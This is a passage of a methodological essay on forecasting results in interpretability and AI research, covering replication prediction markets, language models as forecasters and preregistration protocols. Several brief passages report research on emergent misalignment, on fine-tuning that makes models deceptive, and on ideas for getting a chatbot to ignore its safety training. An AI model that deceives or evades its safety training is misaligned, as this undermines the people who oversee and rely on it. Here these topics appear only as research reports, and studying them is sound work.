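The difference is statistically significant when measured by average absolute error, which was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys. But unlike the Brier score, absolute error rewards exaggeration. A person who believes something is 60% likely has an expected error of 0.48 if they say so, but only 0.40 if they say 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages. In the psychology project, prices ranged from 13% to 88%, and survey averages from 32% to 74%. Gordon and colleagues also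 made the survey forecasts more extreme, by rounding every answer to yes or no and using the share of yeses as the forecast. This reduced the surveys' error to 0.39, almost the same as the markets'.

The published averages, spreads and correlations imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Subtracting 12 points from every survey average, to bring the overall mean down to the true replication rate, would have improved the surveys' score to 0.19, so correcting for optimism would have helped about as much as switching to markets. Nobody could have known the right correction before the first project. By the fourth there was some evidence for one, but applying it would have made the fourth project's forecasts worse.

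The markets also had an advantage in timing. Participants took the survey first, then had ten days to two weeks to read more, think again and watch other people's trades. Some of the improvement might have appeared if they had answered the survey a second time. Judged by the number of correct predictions, the markets were at least as accurate as the surveys in every project, but the gain was small.

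On average, 65% of the eventual reduction in the markets' error happened in the first hour, and 90% within a week. Later trades moved prices without consistently making them more accurate.

### Clues in the published paper

Forecasters in these projects had links to the original papers, which contain useful clues. One is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Among findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less, 34 out of 46 replicated (about 74%), compared with 16 out of 57 among the others (28%).

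A rule that predicts success when the p-value is 0.005 or less, and failure otherwise, would have been right about 75 of 103 findings (34 successes and 41 failures), the same number as the markets. Gordon and colleagues took the cut-off from an earlier proposal to tighten standards of significance, so they did not choose it to suit these data. Market prices still contained more information than the rule, because they distinguish a finding at 55% from one at 85%. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

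Sample size is another clue, because a larger sample gives an experiment more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. In the psychology markets, prices tended to be higher when the replication had more power (a correlation of 0.35) and perhaps when the original did (0.26, not statistically significant). These correlations mean that a forecaster could have done well without a deep understanding of the psychology, though they don't prove that traders looked at sample sizes or p-values.

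The replication projects are therefore good evidence that researchers can tell which published findings will replicate. Predicting a mechanism that nobody has looked for is a different task, because there is no p-value or sample size to check and no earlier team has reported a finding. The people who answered the maze questionnaire had to reason from their beliefs about training, so the 73% accuracy of replication markets is a very poor guide to how well these respondents should have done.

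A closer parallel would be to forecast whether a published circuit appears again when researchers train the same kind of network from different random weights. Forecasters could check how many networks the original team examined, how much more the network's performance fell when the team ablated the circuit than when it ablated random parts, and whether the team picked its examples by hand. Nobody has shown that these clues predict replication in interpretability as p-values do in psychology, but repeating a few dozen findings could test this.

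### Public markets on interpretability

Anyone can open a market on the website Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana. Several of its markets are about what happens inside neural networks, and they illustrate how hard such questions are to settle.

In March 2023, Turner asked readers of *Maze-solving agents* questions about steering vectors in language models. He didn't open prediction markets for these questions, partly because a visible price would anchor readers' answers. A reader opened some anyway, but linked to the group of markets rather than to each one so that others could make their own forecasts before seeing any prices.

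The team was to resolve four of the questions by its "qualitative judgment". One respondent stressed that the forecasts were about how Turner would resolve the questions, which might differ from what the technique could do. Another gave a 50% chance that edits would be hard to make without "substantially degrading capabilities", but explained that the number meant little without specific benchmarks and thresholds.

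The easiest question was whether the method would work for at least one vector in a language model. Three readers put the probability at 85%, 90% and 95%, and the published results support a yes. The same readers put the probability that the method would work better in larger models, "all else equal", at between 55% and 75%. The team later reported that it worked about as well in Vicuna-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, as in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, or perhaps slightly better. GPT-J, with 6 billion, was harder to steer than either. Because these models also differ in how their developers trained them, all else was not equal, and a judge could reasonably answer yes or no. A market on this question was still open after the results came out, but traders had put little money into it.

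Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, created the prediction market *By the end of 2026 will we have…*. It resolves yes if anyone finds a pattern or representation inside a language model of a kind that was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky says a stored fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, would not count, since early AI programs could also represent one. Traders have proposed papers that might qualify, including one on how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which object. But Yudkowsky decides the outcome by his own judgement, so traders have to predict what he will find unfamiliar. He sold all his shares in the market to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

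The Manifold market *Is superposition true?* concerns the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. Its creator planned to resolve it by poll. One listed sign of a yes is that researchers use the assumption often and successfully, and one sign of a no is that they have abandoned this line of research. Either could happen because of fashion or convenience. A correct forecast would show that the trader understood the field's opinion, which is useful but much less so than understanding networks.

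Traders in Manifold's *Does Claude 3.5 have control vector(s) to increase its capabilities?* bet on whether Anthropic ships any version of that model with a steering vector switched on by default to improve its performance. The price stood at 15%, with apparently 29 traders. The question has a factual answer, but outsiders can't inspect the model's activations. Anthropic's own staff are therefore best placed to trade, and the market may never get a reliable answer unless the company publishes one.

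Inside knowledge has affected betting on AI before. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it…* quotes a trader who had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and heard a rumour about when it would come out. She stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as the statement was public. A price that moves because of inside knowledge is accurate, but it doesn't measure traders' judgement.

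More money doesn't guarantee a sensible price either. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) describes an exciting claim that turned out badly for those who bet on it. Prices reached the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, and were about the same on Manifold. The article attributes this to having too few well-informed traders to outweigh the enthusiasts. Announcements about AI also attract many enthusiasts, and few people can judge a claim about a particular layer of a particular network.

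### When a market is worth its cost

For most interpretability projects, a survey is the better choice. A team that can find ten or twenty informed forecasters can ask each of them every question and later score them individually. In a market, people trade only on the questions they choose. In the psychology project, only a little over half of the participants traded in an average market. Those who did could see the current price, so their trades were not independent forecasts.

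The survey is also cheaper. The stakes for the psychology project's active traders came to $9,200, and the market maker could have lost up to about $3,000 more. Play money avoids this expense but gives people less reason to work hard on an obscure question.

Insiders are a greater problem for interpretability than for psychology. Under the rules Dreber and colleagues used, someone who knew that a replication had succeeded could have put $100 into a market at 50% and received $149. The organisers barred fourteen participants from betting on replications they were helping to carry out. But replicators already knew eight of the results when the first round closed, and the organisers had to rely on their promise to keep them secret. A trader can't easily rerun a psychology experiment with hundreds of people to win a bet, but may be able to test a small network with public weights in an afternoon.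 The price would then reflect who had run the test and would not measure foresight. The organisers can prevent this by training the network, or choosing its random starting weights, after trading closes.

A market makes more sense for a large programme of replications, where knowledge is scattered among many people and an outsider can apply the resolution rule. Suppose a consortium wants to know which of 200 published circuits would reappear in newly trained networks, but can test only 40. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on all the findings and choosing at random, after trading ends, which ones to test. Traders would have reason to take every question seriously, and the consortium would get forecasts for the 160 circuits it doesn't test.

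Anyone who opens such a market should run a survey first, as all four replication projects did. The survey adds little work for the participants, and it records what each of them believed before seeing a price, which nobody can recover afterward.

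## Using language models as forecasters

Few teams will survey twenty specialists before every ablation, but a language model can answer the same questions in minutes. If its forecasts were good enough, a team could collect one before each experiment. Researchers first tested such forecasts in neuroscience and later in AI research.

### From neuroscience abstracts to AI experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models and neuroscientists on pairs of abstracts. Each pair contained an original abstract and a version with the same background and method but altered results. The neuroscientists picked the one they thought was real. A model's choice was the abstract with the lower perplexity, a number that is lower the better the model predicts a text word by word. The models were right about 81% of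 the time and the neuroscientists about 63%.

Picking the true result from two written options is easier than forecasting it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that even Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored over 80% after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well, so a model can score well without reading the abstract anything like a scientist would.

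Wen and colleagues set a harder task. They gave language models descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, without any results, and had the models predict which idea had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. They drew the pairs from conference papers, using 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 newer pairs for testing. In every test pair, at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

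GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the older pairs and given a tool for looking up earlier papers, was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning it scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. They call the scores without fine-tuning no better than random guessing, but a coin flipped separately each time would score 25% under these rules. A model could score 52% by answering consistently 80% of the time and being right in 65% of those cases.

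For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Random guessing would do at least as well as the system about 4% of the time. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have raised the human total only to 27. The experts took nine minutes per answer on average, or about 34 hours in total, so a source of forecasts that needs less expert time is attractive.

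The most convincing test used 33 unpublished comparisons. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Each comparison was between a new idea and its baseline, so a simple rule, such as always predicting that the baseline wins, would have been a better benchmark than random guessing.

### Tests from 2026

Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to working machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. The models then carried out the changes, which gave 269 usable results on eight tasks. Five models predicted each new score from the original program, its score and the exact change to the code.

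In the table, R² is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation that predictions and results have in common. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Direction right | R² | Slope of predictions against results | Slope of results against predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
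| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the first slope that all five models underestimate how much a change matters. When a change improved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But forecasts made with incomplete knowledge should vary less than the results, just as a sensible forecast of the temperature a month ahead stays close to the seasonal average. Someone who uses a forecast needs the opposite slope, which measures how large the result tends to be for a given prediction. By this measure, all five models overestimate how much a change matters. The two slopes multiply to R², so the second slope for Opus 5.5 is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80, which means that when it predicts an improvement of one unit, the real improvement averages about 0.8.

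Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, so a model's record on one kind of experiment is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. Training a model on examples with a narrow flaw, such as bad business advice, sometimes makes it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The forecaster sees some of the training examples, a description of the model and a type of failure, such as deception, and gives the probability that fine-tuning will make that failure significantly more common. The test has 426 such questions about held-out models and training examples, and the answer is yes for about 22%.

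The study measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen yes case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5. Seventeen leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.45.

Splitting up the problem worked much better. One model searched the training examples for harmful patterns, and another step rated how strongly and how broadly those patterns pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier cases, then combined these two ratings with how often the failure had emerged in other models and how often the target model already showed it. This system had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134, compared with a Brier score of 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78) for always answering 22%. When GPT-5.6 Sol combined the same four numbers itself, it ranked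 the cases by risk almost as well (AUROC 0.785), but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score, 0.206, was worse than the constant answer's.

*Alignment Forecasting* compares the models with each other and with simple rules, but not with people. It measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match what a model does in open conversation. Like the test by Bansal and colleagues, it covers behaviour and performance, so a model that did well on both tests could still be bad at forecasting representations, algorithms or the effects of edits.

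### Judging a proposal is not forecasting its result

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good research proposals in AI safety. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each of the benchmark's 92 questions pairs two proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence, and the correct answer is the proposal that researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from chance.

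The models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

A low score can also come from a consistent bias. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. According to Baig and colleagues, models tend to favour the proposal that answers the question more directly, although they are instructed not to. Leaving the question out improved accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. A commenter on *TASTE* also suspected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5, which did little reasoning and had no web search.

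Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so even a perfect score would only show that a model shares these researchers' preferences. An experiment whose result everyone can predict is usually a poor proposal, so judging proposals differs from forecasting results. The researchers' recorded discussions involved both. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could settle. They attribute another 21% to differences in how the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty, which no result would settle.

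Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, judged research by its results. Models designed experiments for eight AI development tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's scores with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the models saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, so they could succeed by learning quickly from surprises as well as by predicting results.

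### Ideas from experts against methods found by trial

The same problem affects a study that seems to reflect badly on human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

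For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

The contest is only indirect evidence of how well researchers predict. They gave no probabilities, so a failed idea doesn't necessarily mean a poor forecast, since the researcher may have given it only a 10% chance of working. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, which is why Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

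The agents also had many more attempts, trying between 44 and 221 methods per failure, compared with one to seven human ideas. If every idea, human or not, had the same chance of being the best for its failure, the agents would still have won on all seven failures about 77% of the time.

In a second experiment, agents began each of thirty new runs from one of the researchers' ideas and chose their own direction in thirty others. The two groups reached similar scores, so the researchers' starting ideas added little once agents could learn from results. The ideas may still have been good, since the agents were free to drop them and could often find something as good by themselves.

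Direct evidence would have been easy to collect. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper on its method, and the system froze the text before any result came in. If each paper had included the agent's estimated probability of beating the best score so far, the project would have produced about 1,600 dated forecasts.

### Leaked answers and wrong probabilities

A model can't forecast a result that was in its training data. Turner's maze questionnaire therefore doesn't work as a test of current models, because many of the answers have been online since 2023. Telling a model to ignore what it has read isn't a reliable fix, since Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore even a single sentence they had just read.

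Asking a model whether it recognises a paper is a poor test of whether it has seen the paper before. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a study of whether models can guess which experiments a paper contains, used this check at first. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, claimed to recognise a paper from December 2025. The team then asked models to name the authors from the title, but some got a point just for guessing "Li" or "Wang". A commenter suggested giving a model the title and authors, asking for every detail it can recall, and comparing its answer with that of a model too old to have seen the paper. This is a better check, but a model could have absorbed a result without being able to recall it on request, so it is safer to use results that were still unpublished when the model came out.

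Web search can leak answers as well, so Wen and colleagues let their system retrieve only papers from before June 2024.

When one option is real and the other is invented, the wording may give away the answer. Luo and colleagues tested this by showing models only the sentences that differed between the two abstracts. The models did much worse, so they had relied on more than the wording of those sentences. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might reveal the better idea, such as being more specialised, and tested 289 of them. On average, their system was right 81% of the time when a feature pointed to the better idea and 69% when it pointed to the worse one, so such features helped somewhat but don't explain most of the system's success.

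A question writer can run a similar check by giving a model the possible answers without any description of the network or the experiment. If the model still beats chance, the answers need rewriting. Asking for the probability that a number exceeds a threshold avoids having to invent a false result, but an odd threshold can also be a hint. For example, a model asked whether accuracy will fall by at least 47% may guess that the measured fall was close to that figure.

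Overconfidence is easier to correct, given a record of earlier forecasts. Someone using Opus 5.5 on tasks like those in Bansal and colleagues' test could multiply its predicted changes by 0.8, but that correction might not work for other questions. Bansal and colleagues cite studies in which models gave real-world events probabilities too close to 50% but overestimated the effects of social-science treatments.

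### A procedure for interpretability teams

The following steps would let a team find out, at little cost, whether a model's forecasts are worth having.

1. Use only experiments whose results nobody has published, and preferably ones nobody has run. Choose a model that came out before the experiment, and switch off its web search.

2. Write one prompt and keep it fixed. It should contain everything the human forecasters see, including the sample results and the resolution rule. Try out the wording on old questions that won't count. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) offers a useful pattern: its prompt asks for the median outcome of one fully specified run, rules out tools and search, and tells the model not to infer anything from the order of the material or from the possibility that the run has already happened.

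3. Ask for a probability for every possible answer, including "none of these", and not for a choice. Repeat the question several times with the answers in different orders, and average the results. In *TASTE*, swapping two proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 points. Ten runs of one model still count as one forecaster, because they share its biases.

4. Save the raw answers, the date, the settings and the exact version of the model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which had 14 models forecast training runs, sent all of them requests frozen in September 2026. It recorded the precise version of each model that ran on the team's own machines, but had only the provider's name for the others. A high reasoning setting is probably worth paying for with the strongest models: it raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49 in Bansal and colleagues' test, but made little difference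 to the two weakest models.

5. Put the same questions to a pool of people, and don't let them see the model's answers. *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, asks experts and models for the same confidence ratings, so their calibration can be compared directly.

6. Calculate Brier scores for the model, for the human pool, for the average of the two, and for a constant forecast based on how often earlier questions came out yes. The constant matters because GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked respectable without it.

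If the model forecasts as well as the people over enough questions, the team can use it before every experiment and save the specialists' time for the experiments that matter most. If the model improves on the human pool only when the two are averaged, its forecasts are still worth including. A model that can't beat the constant forecast may still rank the questions well, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The team could then fit a correction to the model's past answers and test the correction on new ones.

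## Booking and scoring forecasts during an interpretability project

The maze team recorded predictions during the project, but they chose which ones to report, and they recorded none before the experiment that became their best-known result. A team can avoid both problems by agreeing, before the project starts, on how it will record and report predictions. Social scientists have had a routine for this since 2020, and machine-learning researchers have tried something similar.

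### The case for asking every time

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argued in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers should routinely collect forecasts of their results. Scientists judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, but there is no systematic record of what a field believed beforehand.

Forecasts could also help researchers publish null results, which journals rarely accept. Researchers normally compare an effect with zero, so a result near zero looks like a failure. Forecasts let them compare it with what experts expected. Suppose most specialists think a certain circuit detects lies, and predict that ablating it will cut a model's accuracy at the task by 40 points. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is informative because it contradicts their forecast.

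DellaVigna and colleagues also argue that forecasts can help researchers choose experiments. They imagine researchers who have a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but can test only three. If the researchers have recorded forecasts for several years, they know whose predictions to trust and can drop the ideas that those people consider hopeless.

DellaVigna and Vivalt now lead the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that supplied the hundred projects in their 2025 study. Posting a survey there is free. According to the platform's *FAQ*, they chose surveys over a prediction market to get independent estimates.

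The Social Science Prediction Platform had 19 projects and about 1,600 predictions after nearly ten months, Hoeberling reports in *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*. By June 2026 it listed 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. A standing panel helps to fill the surveys. Its members receive $200 for their first six months if they complete 80% of the projects posted, according to the platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*. At that rate, a twenty-person interpretability panel would cost $8,000 a year.

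Researchers often use forecasts to answer the complaint that a result was obvious. McKenzie and Miguel describe this complaint in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* When a programme works, critics say that giving people things obviously makes them better off, and when it fails, they say that it obviously left the underlying problems in place. In one of their examples, three attempts to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia had smaller effects than experts had predicted. In another, the most effective way of paying health workers in Sierra Leone was not the one most forecasters had picked.

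McKenzie and Miguel also suggest looking at the forecasts before a study begins. If almost everyone expects no effect, the researchers still have time to strengthen the treatment or enlarge the sample. DellaVigna and Vivalt have since worked out how to scale down forecasts, give more weight to accurate forecasters, and use the adjusted forecasts to design experiments with more statistical power.

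More than 50 papers had used forecasts from the website by early 2025. Researchers evidently find the forecasts useful, but this use isn't evidence that the research has improved.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried a stricter procedure, in which reviewers accept a paper before its experiments begin. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues argue that the field rewards beating the best previous score. Researchers leave out their negative results, which other groups then waste time rediscovering. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the organisers held pre-registration workshops at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2020 and 2021.

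According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, researchers submitted proposals of up to five pages in September for the 2021 pre-registration workshop. They learned in October whether reviewers had accepted the proposals, and had until the following May to submit the results. Reviewers then mainly checked that the researchers had honestly attempted the planned experiments.

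The 2020 workshop produced 23 finished papers, which appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. In 2021 the organisers accepted ten proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021) lists only three finished papers. One of the other seven proposals was to measure how well certain methods explain a network's decisions. Some of the seven may have appeared elsewhere. Readers can't tell from the 2021 volume how often the proposed ideas worked, because the researchers who dropped out may have been the ones with disappointing results.

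*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lighter procedure. Before training a model, researchers fill in a short form that fixes the question, the data and the measure of success. Before the final test, they fill in another that fixes the model. The paper illustrates why the measure matters with an attempt to predict how often people share social media posts. Predictions of whether a post would reach ten shares were close to 100% accurate, but predictions of the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the more flattering result.

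Hofman and colleagues also had machine-learning researchers try the forms on an example problem. Several might have overestimated their model's accuracy if they had not followed the procedure.

These schemes record a plan but don't require researchers to estimate how likely each result is. Adding an estimate takes a few seconds per prediction.

### A protocol and what it costs

The times below are rough estimates for a project with four team members, twenty questions and twenty outside forecasters.

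| Step | Team's time | Other people's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the planned experiments | 2 hours | – |
| 2. Write the questions | 8 hours | – |
| 3. Answer privately and seal the answers | 2 hours | – |
| 4. Collect outside forecasts | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| 5. Run the experiments | no extra time | – |
| 6. Resolve the questions | – | 3 hours |
| 7. Calculate the scores | 1 hour | – |
| 8. Publish everything | 3 hours | – |
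| Total | 19 hours | 8 hours |

If the four people work full time for three months, 19 hours is about 1% of their time. Writing the questions takes the longest, at a little over 20 minutes each, because every question needs a resolution rule that someone outside the project could apply.

The team should list the experiments before anyone thinks about questions, then write at least one question for each experiment. Otherwise people will choose easy questions. A forecaster who assigns 95% probability to twenty safe predictions and is right about nineteen gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything unusual. If the list is too long, the team can write questions for a random sample of the experiments. Easy questions may still get through, but if outside forecasters answer them too, the outsiders will score just as well and nobody's score on those questions will look impressive.

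The full protocol suits experiments that the team plans at least two weeks ahead. Exploratory work moves faster, and the team may have abandoned half of its plans by the time twenty outsiders have replied. For experiments planned later than that, a line in a shared log is enough, with the date, what the person is about to try, and a probability. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that preregistrations range from a basic design to a comprehensive protocol. In Li and Sreedhar's study of pronouns, one training run took about half an hour, so a one-minute forecast would hardly have slowed them down.

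*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low costs make preregistration more necessary. It is responding to a 2023 paper that doubts there is much benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". For $20, a researcher could try twenty versions of such an experiment. If none of them has a real effect and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. With a log, readers could see the other attempts.

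Team members should answer privately before they discuss the questions, because their forecasts would otherwise converge on the most confident person's view. They also need proof of when they made their forecasts. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, used file timestamps and hashes for this. A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A team can therefore publish the hash immediately and the forecasts later.

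The study kept its hashes in the project's own repository and describes them as local records. A sceptic would be more convinced by a hash in a public post, or by a registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, which dates a document and can keep it private until the researchers release it. Each file should include some random words, because otherwise anyone could uncover a forecast such as "60%" by hashing every percentage. Each person should also seal all their answers in one file, since someone who seals ten files with different forecasts can later open only the best one.

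Public scoring may make people less candid. A junior researcher might not want to put 15% on the project leader's favourite idea, or might answer 50% to everything to avoid looking foolish. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* promises never to give researchers a respondent's name or email address, but warns that other answers could still identify someone. In a team of four, colleagues would easily guess who wrote what. The team could instead publish only its average and range for each question, and have the adjudicator tell members their own scores in private. Anyone who later says they saw a result coming can open their sealed file to show whether they did.

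**Asking outsiders.** The platform's guide recommends a description of one or two pages and a survey that takes 10 to 15 minutes. Twenty questions about unfamiliar experiments would take longer, so the team could split them into two forms of ten, keeping questions about the same experiment together. If ten specialists and ten other machine-learning researchers each fill out one form, with each group split evenly between the two, every question would get five answers from each group. The team can also collect forecasts from a language model at this stage.

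Outside forecasters may guess the result from being asked about it. A promise like Turner's to publish whatever the result helps, but it is safer to ask early as well. The Social Science Prediction Platform advises collecting forecasts before the results are known, partly because researchers who know them may ask only about unusual ones. The team can keep working during the two weeks it takes to collect forecasts by running the code, leaving the output unopened and telling the forecasters so.

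The team also has to decide when to look at the forecasts. Someone who knows that everybody expects a method to fail may work harder to make it succeed. Hoeberling explains that for this reason the website records both when people made their forecasts and when researchers gained access to them. But a team that wants to use the forecasts to choose its experiments has to see them early. One solution is for the adjudicator to read them first and tell the team only which questions divided the forecasters most.

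If the plan changes while the experiments are running, the team should record each change with a date and leave the original text in place. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* revised its design once, to correct a mistake in the specification, before anyone had seen data from the experiment. The revision used only data set aside for pilot tests. Li and Sreedhar also banned adding training runs to an experiment after seeing its result, so they couldn't keep adding runs until a prediction came true.

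Once the adjudicator has applied the rules, the team should publish every question with its forecasts and result, including questions that became void and experiments that never took place. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of network layers with a known mathematical law built in, registered 130 predictions and reports that 83 met their thresholds. It separately marks predictions that got the direction right but missed the threshold, and never counts them as successes. It also reports four predictions that were withdrawn, never triggered or inconclusive.

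The team should also say what it did not register. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how researchers grade automatically written explanations of neurons, lists its registered tests with their outcomes, followed by its unregistered analyses. This is especially useful because "prediction" in papers about networks doesn't always mean a forecast made before the result. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* includes predictions that were derived from separate measurements of single models only after the group experiments were over. These predictions, which the paper clearly labels as unregistered, can test a theory but aren't forecasts.

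### Reading the scores

*LawKAN*'s predictions succeeded 64% of the time, and Li and Sreedhar's succeeded 65% of the time, excluding void predictions. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how risky the predictions were, because either would be impressive for daring predictions but poor for safe ones.

In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Chencheng Zhu studied what happens inside a language model when someone merges two fine-tuned versions of it by adding their weight changes. The table covers seventeen of Zhu's forecasts that have a stated probability and a clear verdict, drawn from the original study, an audit of its numerical precision and three follow-ups.

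| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Average confidence | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 5 | 52% | 2 (40%) |
| 60–65% | 7 | 61% | 4 (57%) |
| 70–75% | 5 | 71% | 3 (60%) |
| All | 17 | 61% | 9 (53%) |

The predictions Zhu felt surer of came true more often. Zhu's probabilities implied about 10.5 successes, and nine occurred. This is consistent with good calibration, but groups of five to seven forecasts are too small to rule out poor calibration. For five other predictions, Zhu gave only "high" as the confidence. Three held and two had mixed results, but nobody can score them without a numerical probability, so a forecasting form should accept only numbers for confidence.

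Two of the eight failures were near misses. Zhu predicted that a quantity would fall steadily with network depth in all three training runs, but in one run it rose by 0.0003 between two depths. The other prediction held in five of six conditions and missed by 0.8% in the sixth. Zhu counted both as failures, as the rules required. The next table gives the Brier scores with and without this strict scoring.

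| Forecast | Near misses count as failures | Near misses count as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% on everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The overall success rate on everything | 0.25 | 0.23 |

On the strict rules, Zhu did no better than someone who answered 50% throughout. On the lenient ones, Zhu beat both baselines. With so few questions, two borderline verdicts can decide whether a forecaster appears to have any insight. (The overall success rate is a demanding baseline, because nobody knows it until the end. A fairer one would be the success rate in the team's previous project.)

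Even with perfect calibration, forecasts like Zhu's, between 45% and 75%, have an expected score of about 0.23, so Zhu could not have scored much better. A score near 0.25 can mean that the forecaster knew little, or that the team picked questions that were hard for anyone to predict, which are often the ones worth asking. Outside forecasts on the same questions help to distinguish these explanations, and a score of 0.25 is good if outsiders score 0.35.

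Sorting the results by topic can be more informative than a single hit rate. Li and Sreedhar's predictions about destroying the pronoun rule were all correct, apart from two void ones, but their predictions about restoring it were correct in only three of six cases. They understood how the network loses the rule better than how it might get it back.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose someone claims that 80% of their predictions about mechanisms come true, when the real figure is 70%. A standard way to choose the sample size is to require a test that wrongly rejects a true claim only 5% of the time and has an 80% chance of exposing this false one. The number of forecasts needed is

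n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Bigger exaggerations are much easier to detect.

| True success rate | Forecasts needed to tell it from a claimed 80% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17 |
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | 137 |
| 75% | 528 |

A project with twenty questions could therefore expose a boaster, but not someone who is slightly overconfident.

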